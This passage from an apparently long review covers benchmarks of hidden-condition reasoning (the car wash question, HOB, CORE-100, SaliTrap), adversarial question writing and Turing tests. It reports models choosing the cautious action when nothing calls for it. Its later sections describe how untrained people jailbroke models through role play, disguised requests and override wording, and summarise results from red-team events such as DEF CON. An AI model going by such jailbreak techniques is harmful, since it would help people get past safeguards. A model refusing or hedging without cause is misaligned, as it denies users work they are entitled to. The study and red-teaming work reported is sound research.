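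They then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at any distance, so if the hidden condition controlled the decision, s would stay below zero and distance would make no difference. In all seven models, distance made a large difference. The car wash curve had almost the same shape as the coffee curve (correlation 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by a roughly constant amount. The condition made "drive" more likely at every distance, but the answer still depended largely on distance.

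| Model | First favours driving to the coffee shop at | First favours driving to the car wash at |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

For a coffee shop 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B had a score of +8.4, which makes "walk" about 4,400 times as likely as "drive". For a car wash at the same distance, the score was +4.9, which makes "walk" about 130 times as likely. The condition cut the odds by a factor of more than thirty, but "walk", the wrong answer, was still far more likely than "drive".

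GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score was only +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the condition was enough to change its answer to "drive". Anyone who tested only the viral question this way would conclude that it understood the condition better than the other six models. In Opper's test, which also required a reason, it was right once in ten tries.

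A model's score can change with distance without causing a wrong answer, because the model answers "drive" as long as the score stays below zero. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the price at a cheap shop that doesn't offer the service the user needs. The price affected the scores, but five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price. So a model can be reliable even if the hidden condition is only one influence on its decision, as long as that condition carries enough weight. The method measures only a model's immediate leaning, because none of the models could reason before answering.

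### Which conditions models miss

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, a set of 500 prompts that they gave to 14 models ten times each. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden condition rules out the tempting answer. The conditions fall into five families:

- **Presence:** something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
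- **Capability:** the method can't do the job, like carrying a sofa home on foot.
- **Validity:** the plan breaks a precondition, like driving on a flat tyre.
- **Scope:** the place doesn't offer the service, like a petrol station that doesn't repair tyres.
- **Procedure:** a step or a time window gets in the way, like a shop that has closed.

The models answered correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They averaged only 61.5% on presence conditions, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% on the other families. On presence conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%. The viral car wash question involves a presence condition, the hardest family for the models, so it is a poor guide to how they handle hidden conditions in general.

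Accuracy also depended on the strength of the tempting cue. Nineteen of the scenarios had versions with a strong, medium or weak cue, such as a car wash just outside the front door, ten minutes' walk away or two miles away. Fifty metres is about as strong a cue as the question allows. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak one.

HOB also included 141 prompts with the condition removed. In one, the user goes to the car wash to pick up a gift card, so walking is fine. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these prompts than on the originals, and average accuracy fell to 73.9%. Apparently some models had learned to recommend the cautious option whether or not there was a reason for it. But many of the rewritten prompts differed from the originals in several ways, by about ten words on average, so changes other than the missing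 condition may have affected the results.

### Why a right answer can mislead

A model might answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever someone asks this kind of question. Both models give the same answer to the viral question, but if the user is only buying a gift card, the first will switch to "walk" and the second won't.

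Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, around this idea. It has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a tiny edit. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can easily carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed that action. Two more people compared the versions side by side to check that nothing else had changed. The researchers started with 141 candidates and fixed the selection rules before testing any model. The car wash scenario apparently didn't qualify, since its identifier is on the list of rejected candidates, but the list doesn't show whether people disagreed about the answer or found the wording unnatural.

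The score is called selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action the condition calls for when the condition applies (the "active" version), and p_R is how often it chooses that same action after the edit removes the condition. If the action is driving, a perfect model always chooses it in the first case and never in the second, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has S = 1 − 1 = 0, although it would answer every version of the viral question correctly. A model that always answers "walk" also scores 0, as does one that chooses by coin toss (0.5 − 0.5 = 0).

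Ten models answered each question seven times, with the default reasoning settings. These are some of the results:

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always says "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
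| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

GPT-5.4 respected the condition 92% of the time when it applied, but also acted as if it applied 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity was only 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. All ten models acted on an absent condition more often than they missed a real one. A test that asks only questions with a hidden condition therefore overrates all ten and ranks them in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score in Opper's test, never missed a condition here either, but it came fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the cautious action in both versions. In the other 81 its choice followed the condition, so most of its right answers were due to the condition rather than general caution.

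The human figure is somewhat inflated, because scenarios were dropped when the people being scored disagreed on them. Selectivity also weights the two mistakes equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed.

The models again did worst on presence conditions. When these applied, the ten models respected them 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for each of the other families. GPT-5.4 respected them only 47% of the time. When asked about crossing the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem. This is true of GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, although there were only 16 such scenarios.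 The researchers collected the answers in July 2026, so the results don't cover models released later.

The viral question is probably much less useful for testing newer models. IBM's Danilevsky said that people who try it at home will find it no longer works, because it has been all over Reddit and "It's been learned." A user who gets the answer "drive" today can learn more by also asking the gift card question, repeating both questions several times in separate conversations, and checking that the answers to the two questions differ.

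The same problem can arise when another model grades such a test. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers already scored by a simple program. When the grader received only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the program's on all 480 answers. When it also received a description of the hidden condition, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where the condition no longer applied.

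### Whether a better prompt fixes the problem

If a model can correct itself after one follow-up question, better instructions at the start might prevent the mistake. Jo tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each set of instructions 20 times. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made its answers longer but no more accurate. Adding a template borrowed from job interviews raised its score from 0% to 85%. The template made the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. Combining the template with facts about the user and further background raised the score to 100%.

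Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. In all 17 successes with the template alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Because a model's earlier words influence its later ones, writing that the car has to go somewhere makes "drive" a natural continuation. When given only the facts about the user, the model succeeded just 30% of the time, even though those facts included where the car was.

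A few weeks later, Jo went back to InterviewMate, an interview coaching program that used the same template, and found that it often gave the wrong answer, "walk" (*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, 2026). Jo had first become interested in the question because the program answered it correctly, but the program's instructions had since grown to more than 60 lines. With the template alone, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. With the template inside the long instructions, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

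Jo thinks the likely reason is that some of the added instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", push the model to answer before it reasons. In one response the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and finished by telling the user to drive. This fits the explanation well, but Jo didn't test it by removing only those instructions. The long prompt also told the model to act as a candidate in a job interview and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and either of these could have hurt its answer to the car wash question.

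Jo's trials also show that a right answer can hide a failure. With the long prompt, the model answered "drive" six times, but in only two of those answers did it mention that the car needed to be at the car wash. With the template alone, it mentioned this in all 100, which is decent evidence that the template got the model to use the condition. But Jo never tried a version in which walking was correct, so some of the gain could have come from the model favouring driving in general.

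Li and colleagues made that check with other prompts and found little benefit. They gave four models three kinds of instruction: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its score by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, lowered the same model's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began to apply conditions that weren't there. Its accuracy on questions with a real condition hardly changed, so a test made up only of those questions would not have shown the harm.

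Telling models to list the conditions had looked promising on the earlier benchmark, HOB, where the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the carefully matched pairs, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04. Llama 4 Scout also improved on HOB, but only on prompts without a hidden condition, and the instruction made it worse on those with one. The benchmarks differ in format, grading and how closely the pairs match, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Only four models and one wording of each instruction were tested, so some other prompt might work.

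### Plans that can't work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a harder test based on the same idea. In each of its 1,145 items, a user asks for help with a plan that can't work and includes numbers that invite a calculation. The user might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, fill up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing the plan.

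Claude Opus 4.7, the best of twelve models, did this for 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 did so for 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. Models did worse on items that contained more numbers.

These scores are low partly because of how the benchmark was built. A strong reasoning model attempted each candidate item. If it failed and the wording sounded natural, the item could go into the benchmark. If it spotted the problem, another model rewrote the item to hide the problem better, and the reasoning model tried again. Wu and colleagues then kept up to five of the best versions of each idea, scoring versions higher if they caused worse failures. They state that SaliTrap exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Opus 4.7 failed on 45% of the items, but it wouldn't necessarily accept 45% of the impossible plans that users bring to it.

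In many of the failures, the model noticed the problem but helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of all items, and it recognised the trap and refused on another 27.1%, so it went along with the plan at most 62% of the times it noticed something wrong. Wu and colleagues report a compliance rate of 86.2% after the model recognised the trap, but they calculated it only from GLM-5.1's failures.

Wu and colleagues then retested the cases in which four of the models had detected the problem but complied anyway. When asked about the underlying fact alone, without the plan or the numbers, each model answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. Telling the models about the problem outright worked about as well. A gentler hint to consider whether the plan was feasible corrected more than 90% of the failures for two of the four models.

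The researchers conclude from this that the models have the relevant common sense and that the framing of the task suppresses it. For these cases the conclusion is sound but not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment on cases in which a model worked out the whole plan without any sign of having noticed the problem, which would have been more informative.

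They also ran the full benchmark with a general instruction added, such as one to check first whether the task is feasible or one warning that the request might rest on an impossible premise. Every version substantially raised both models' scores. But SaliTrap contains only plans that can't work, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. Without matching requests for plans that do work, like the second version of each scenario in CORE-100, the benchmark can't show how much of the gain came from spotting impossible plans rather than from objecting more often.

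## Writing questions that models get wrong

People have little reason to post the questions that chatbots answered correctly, so viral examples like the car wash question don't show how hard it is to write a question that a chatbot gets wrong. Some researchers have measured the difficulty by asking people to write such questions for a particular model and recording their attempts.

### How the procedure works

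A person writes a question, sees the model's answer, and revises the question if the model got it right. Once the model gets it wrong, other people check that the question is fair, usually by answering it themselves. Without this check, the writer could make any model seem to fail by asking something vague or by listing a wrong answer as the correct one.

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Trick Me If You Can*, 2018) asked people who write for quizbowl, a quiz competition for American schools and universities, to write questions that a model would get wrong. A quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that get steadily easier, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. While the writers typed, the screen showed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced the model most.

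In the researchers' example, a writer drafts a question whose answer is Johannes Brahms. The first clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms some pieces of music, and the model answers correctly. The writer notices that Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaces it with a description of Pohl's job, and the model then answers Chopin. A later clue mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which the model links to Brahms, so the writer gives the title in German and the model gets the answer wrong again.

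The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Writers who couldn't beat the model could submit their question anyway, so not all of the questions fooled it. To check for fairness, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of the questions and 60 ordinary ones to experienced players, who got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the new questions were clearly no harder for these players. They were much harder for computers. A system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones, although nobody had written them with that system in mind.

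### Crowdworkers against early language models

Quizbowl writers are hobbyists with unusual knowledge, whereas Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs. Each worker read a short text and wrote a statement that, according to the text, was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The model then had to classify the statement as one of the three. One text explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model classified this as correct.

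Workers had up to five tries at each text in the first round and ten in later rounds. An error counted as confirmed only if at least two other people agreed on the correct label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the statements they had just collected, and had the workers try to fool it.

| Round | Model | Attempts the model seemed to get wrong | Confirmed errors | Attempts per confirmed error |
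|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 5.5 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 12.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained further | 17.5% | 8.6% | 11.6 |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019 that the researchers had trained to sort text into categories. The rate of confirmed errors fell by about half after the first round and then held steady, but the third round also added news, fiction and other new kinds of text. On Wikipedia texts alone, the rate kept falling, to 6.9%. Each confirmed error took an average of about three minutes to find in the first round, six in the second and five in the third.

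The check removed 38% of the apparent errors in the first round and about half in the other two. A better model makes fewer real mistakes, so unclear statements and wrong labels make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Anyone who counted only the model's disagreements with the writer would have missed much of the improvement.

Crowdworkers did far better in *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), where they wrote questions about a passage and highlighted the answer in it. They beat BiDAF, the oldest of the three models, with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%. These workers had passed training and screening, and their task was different, so the gap between the two studies doesn't mean they were more talented.

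As the models improved, the questions also became harder for people. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer. By this lenient standard, 88% of the questions that BiDAF got wrong were answerable, compared with 83% of those that RoBERTa got wrong.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a website that could host many tasks using this procedure. They reported confirmed error rates of 33% to 35% for labelling statements, answering questions about a passage and judging whether a review was positive. The rate was 44% for detecting hate speech, a task that used trained analysts instead of crowdworkers. They warn against comparing rates across tasks, because the models and screens differed. The 33% for labelling statements is puzzling, since nearly all the examples came from Adversarial NLI,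 where the overall rate was under 10%. The higher figure may cover only the newest round.

Kiela and colleagues noted that finding good examples was getting harder, and predicted that linguists who knew how to explore a model's weak points would become essential.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest recent project, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), relied on specialists, but mostly in subjects other than language models. It collected questions from nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. It offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author. One question, which few people could have written or answered, asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

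The website tested each question on several leading models before the writer could submit it. If the question had a short written answer, every model had to get it wrong. Questions that passed this test went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who suggested improvements, and then to a second round of review for approval.

| Stage | Number | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Logged attempts | over 70,000 | 100% |
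| Questions that defeated the models | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Questions in the public exam | 2,500 | under 4% |

Even specialists needed more than five attempts for each question that the models got wrong, and about 28 for each question in the public exam. The second figure slightly overstates the difficulty, because the organisers also kept some accepted questions private.

Selecting questions this way tends to raise the share with wrong official answers. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question is kept. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and nearly all of those defeated the models, about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would be faulty.

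The review wasn't designed to catch all of these, since reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors, hired students to work through a sample, and removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. In their final check of 200 questions, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers, even after the writers had a chance to defend them.

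FutureHouse, a research organisation, had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. Phan and colleagues checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Some of the disputed answers may be right, since question writers could draw on unpublished results from their own experiments. But if about 15% of the answers are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85%, and small differences between models near that level would mean little.

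When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 scored 8.0%, and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Developers have since replaced those first models several times, so these scores don't show what a leading model can do in late 2026.

The models also gave their wrong answers with high confidence. Phan and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence, and by their measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 73 percentage points.

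### Questions that are hard only for models

A hummingbird's tail bone defeats people as well as models. For a question to show that a model lacks something people have, people need to be able to answer it. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, designed a score for this called AdvScore. It builds on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of a question and the skill of the people answering it from the same set of results:

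p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here p is the chance of a right answer, β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. When skill equals difficulty, p is 50%. A question with two defensible answers, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", has a γ near zero, because more skill hardly raises p.

AdvScore starts with the margin μ, which is p for a typical skilled person minus p for a typical skilled model. "Skilled" means above average among those tested. The score is then:

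AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The term δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people, which is a sign that a question is unclear. The term κ raises the score of questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. A positive score means that skilled people do better than skilled models.

Sung and colleagues applied the score to four sets of questions, using ten models released up to 2024. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31. The set from Wallace and colleagues scored 0.13, down sharply from its score against 2020 models. The other two scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means people now did worse on them than the models did. One of these two, Bamboogle, used questions that join two facts, such as the capital of the second-largest US state. Researchers had chosen such questions because models often got them wrong, but by 2022 models no longer did.

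The penalty for unclear questions lowered the score by at most 10% at the levels of disagreement in these four sets, so most of the quality control had to come from people. In early trials, crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions, so Sung and colleagues recruited trivia experts instead. These writers produced 399 questions, of which 182 remained after an expert edited them and players pointed out problems. In a typical successful question, players must name the play you get by taking away four from a group including Barnard and Smith. Those are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*. The question needs no specialist research, but inventing it takes some skill.

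### Whether selected questions can measure ability

Bowman and Dahl object to building tests from questions that a model got wrong (*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, 2021). That model is certain to score low on such a test, but the score doesn't necessarily measure its general ability.

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and have no failures in common. On a test made from the first model's 100 failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%. A test made from the second model's failures would reverse the result, though the two are equally accurate on the full set. A developer could therefore rise in the rankings with a model that makes as many mistakes as the one used to select the questions, but on different questions.

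Adversarial NLI reports similar results. Nie and colleagues tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same ordinary data and on none of the new statements.

| | Ordinary test | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa did slightly better than BERT on the ordinary test and seemed much better on statements that workers had written to fool BERT, but BERT did better on statements written to fool RoBERTa.

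Humanity's Last Exam probably has the same bias. Its organisers used o1, but not o3-mini, to select the questions, which may explain part of o3-mini's lead. They acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design.

Bowman and Dahl also argue that keeping only the questions a model gets wrong removes whatever the model already does well from the test. A reading test built this way may contain hardly any simple questions, so a later model could become worse at them without its score falling.

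Kiela and colleagues accept much of this criticism, agreeing that the questions may be unnatural and that nobody can select against models that don't exist yet. Their main reply is that average performance matters less than the worst case if people will rely on a model for something critical. To limit the bias, they recommend selecting against several different models at once, keeping the questions from every round, and also testing on ordinary questions.

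Some evidence also suggests that writers find weaknesses shared by more than one model. In Adversarial NLI, random guessing would score 33%, and both models scored below that in rounds 2 and 3. In the quizbowl study, questions written to fool a simple search system also fooled two neural networks, although questions written to fool one of those networks rarely fooled the search system.

These replies justify using such questions to find weaknesses, but not treating the score as a measure of general ability. Bowman and Dahl suggest a better use of the method, which is to have people test several models and compare how hard it is to find a fair question that each one gets wrong. The result then depends on the number of attempts, including failed ones, which a test made only from the successes doesn't record.

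### Exposing a machine in five minutes

In a Turing test, people try to elicit replies that show a model isn't human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers take turns as interrogators. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was which. A typical game had only eight messages.

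In a Turing test, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, so they did worse than chance. With only a basic instruction to seem human, it fooled them 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled them 23% of the time, so they could usually spot a weak imitation.

Most interrogators didn't probe very hard. In 61% of the games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12% of the games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were most often right when they said something bizarre to see the reaction or used a well-known jailbreak phrase, but few tried either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Because interrogators chose their own approach, those who used the more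 effective ones may have been better at the game anyway. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn these techniques.

Knowledge questions have become less useful for telling a model from a person, because the model usually knows more. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged someone to be human for not knowing something. In the games classified in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), 23% of interrogators' efforts went into knowledge and reasoning, about twice the share in the later test, though the two tests had different formats.

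Five minutes split between two conversations gives interrogators little time to identify the machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports a replication with 15-minute games in which some models still passed, but by a narrower margin.

Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. The study didn't specifically recruit experts, so trained interrogators might do better.

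### Who can still write them

Writing academic questions that models get wrong has become work for specialists. In 2019, crowdworkers with no special knowledge produced an apparent error in about one of every six attempts against RoBERTa. Five years later, academics writing about their own fields succeeded about as often against the models of that time. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the academics needed far more knowledge to get a similar result.

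Researchers turned from crowdworkers to experienced writers partly because models had become harder to fool, but also because crowdworkers' questions were often unclear. Wallace and colleagues had already chosen quiz enthusiasts in 2018, when models were weak.

The specialists who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam needed to know subjects such as anatomy or ancient Hebrew, and the website showed them whether the models had failed. Most weren't the kind of specialist Kiela and colleagues had predicted. A classicist with no technical training is still a non-expert in language models, but she can write questions that most users can't.

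People without technical training can still write everyday questions with a hidden condition that models get wrong, by editing a riddle or asking about an errand. A Mastodon user came up with the car wash question, for example. Researchers then turn these questions into larger tests, sometimes using software to do much of the writing. For SaliTrap, one model rewrote questions until another failed them. The best models now match people on SimpleBench's everyday questions, so a lay writer probably needs more attempts than two years ago. It's uncertain how many more, because the crowdworker studies that counted attempts used models from before ChatGPT, and the people who post viral questions don't record the attempts that didn't work.

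## Untrained people trying to break a model's rules

Wherever researchers have counted, at least some untrained people have gotten a model to break its rules, often after several failed attempts. These failures might seem harder for ordinary users to find than wrong answers, because developers usually anticipate forbidden requests but rarely anticipate trick questions. Most of the counts come from models from 2022 and 2023, and from requests that developers guard against only lightly, such as those for an invented news story or a prejudiced remark.

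### Inventing a jailbreak without training

The most direct test comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They called the 46 who chose 5 or less "novices" and the 46 who chose 6 or more "experts". Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to help create a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked, and half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. The researchers scored every answer by hand, from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed story.

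Thirty-nine novices and 11 experts tried simply asking, and the model refused every time. Then 21 novices made small changes to their requests, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these also failed. Some novices got only refusals. Others worked out for themselves the broad strategies already circulating online, such as role play or disguising the purpose of the request, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. Novices also came up with a new kind of disguise, and everyone who used it got a detailed story at least once.

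Failed attempts were common across the group. Yu and colleagues later ran an automated rewriting system on 766 of them, so the 92 participants must have averaged at least eight each. The system got 729 of those attempts to work within 100 rounds of changes, probably as much because GPT-3.5's safeguards were weak as because the system was effective.

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". This is fair if it means that people could succeed without expertise, but the experts more often got detailed answers and more often succeeded several times. Much of their advantage may have come from knowing what other people had already posted. Of the 46 experts, 41 imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords, while the novices had to start from scratch.

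Help from ChatGPT made no significant difference to participants' best scores (p = 0.116). If the help had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that people don't need an AI's help to jailbreak a model, and the successes of those who worked alone support that. But with only 46 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nine participants asked ChatGPT directly to write the jailbreak for them, and it refused.

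These results don't carry over easily to other models or other requests. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times. A fake news story is also a mild request, and fairly easy to disguise because it closely resembles innocent ones, such as satire or a scene in a novel. The novices and experts were also closer in knowledge than those labels suggest. Someone who rated themselves 5 out of 10 may have known a good deal about jailbreaking, and few of the experts rated themselves 8 or higher. Because people could stop at any time, a novice who never succeeded may have given up early.

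### What success rates from large groups measure

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in short conversations. They made 38,961 attacks and rated each one from 0 to 4. By their own ratings, about 35% succeeded.

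This figure is a poor estimate of how often untrained people get past safeguards, because about 70% of the attacks were on models that hardly had any. Some were plain language models, and others only had sample conversations in their prompt to encourage good behaviour, which made no discernible difference to how often workers reported success. Workers had the least success when software generated 16 answers and showed them only the two that a separate model rated least harmful, though Anthropic's researchers thought this was partly because the chosen answers tended to be evasive. Workers always saw two answers at each turn and picked the more harmful one, so they had twice as many chances as an ordinary chatbot user.

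About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were consistently better at it than others, so the 35% also isn't the rate for a typical worker. Workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so a few reused a simple template and changed only a word or two each time. Even this large, motivated group never tried some kinds of attack that Anthropic's own staff found to work in informal testing, including a form of role play.

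The largest public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where visitors attacked eight models in 50-minute sessions. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, who could choose from 21 challenges.

| | Number | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 17,469 | 100% |
| Submitted for grading | 6,384 | 37% |
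| Accepted by the judges | 2,702 | 15% |

This is an average of 1.2 accepted successes per person, but the three winners had 58 between them. Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the 42% acceptance rate measures how often the judges agreed with them (the slides give 45%, which doesn't match the counts). The share of conversations that led to an accepted success, 15%, is closer to a success rate for attempts. Neither figure measures the share of people who succeeded at least once.

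In the individual challenges, judges accepted 76% of submissions with faulty maths, 61% of those with invented geography and 45% of those with false statements about the law, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. These percentages also exclude attempts that participants gave up on without submitting.

ITPro Today concluded that the chatbots were easy to lead into inaccuracies but rather hard to trick into breaking their rules, except that they were bad at protecting sensitive information. The most popular challenge, with 2,350 conversations, was to extract a hidden credit card number. But Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) concluded from the same event that people trying to get around safeguards were winning. Neither conclusion follows from the overall total, because it mixes wrong answers with broken rules. Eight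 of the 21 challenges asked for false or contradictory statements, and these drew about a third of all conversations.

Individual stories from the event are no better a guide to how much skill mattered. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, an 11-year-old says he "broke, like, probably seven AI", while a man with 30 years in the software industry and 20 years of hacking contests says he struggled. But the boy got a model to give directions to a volcano that doesn't exist, and the organisers had rated the geography challenge as suitable for beginners. The models also differed greatly, and at least one had few or no safeguards. Many visitors to a hackers' conference also have some training, although the organisers flew in 220 students.

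In the autumn of 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, opened its exercise to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. A model's rules aren't always about safety, and a user who gets a forbidden spoiler has done little harm. The exercise doesn't show how well untrained people did, because the paper gives no success rates and the organisers had also specifically invited AI researchers and security professionals.

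Later events have been less suited to answering that question. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that the 2024 DEF CON contest was more procedural than the 2023 contest, which had focused on challenges that almost anyone could try.

### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

People often disagree about whether a model has broken a rule. At DEF CON, one participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the experts who graded the challenge couldn't agree on whether this was a failure. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations. When they reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement between the reviewers and the original worker was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The workers' count of 35% would probably have been quite different if other people had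 judged the conversations.

Automated judges can differ even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested one class of attack on three open-weight models. A keyword-matching program scored 96.0% of attempts as successful, while a language model with stricter scoring instructions scored only 2.7% as successful. That gap is larger than any plausible difference between novices and experts, so success rates from studies with different judges can't be used to compare the people who took part.

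### Getting biased answers with plain questions

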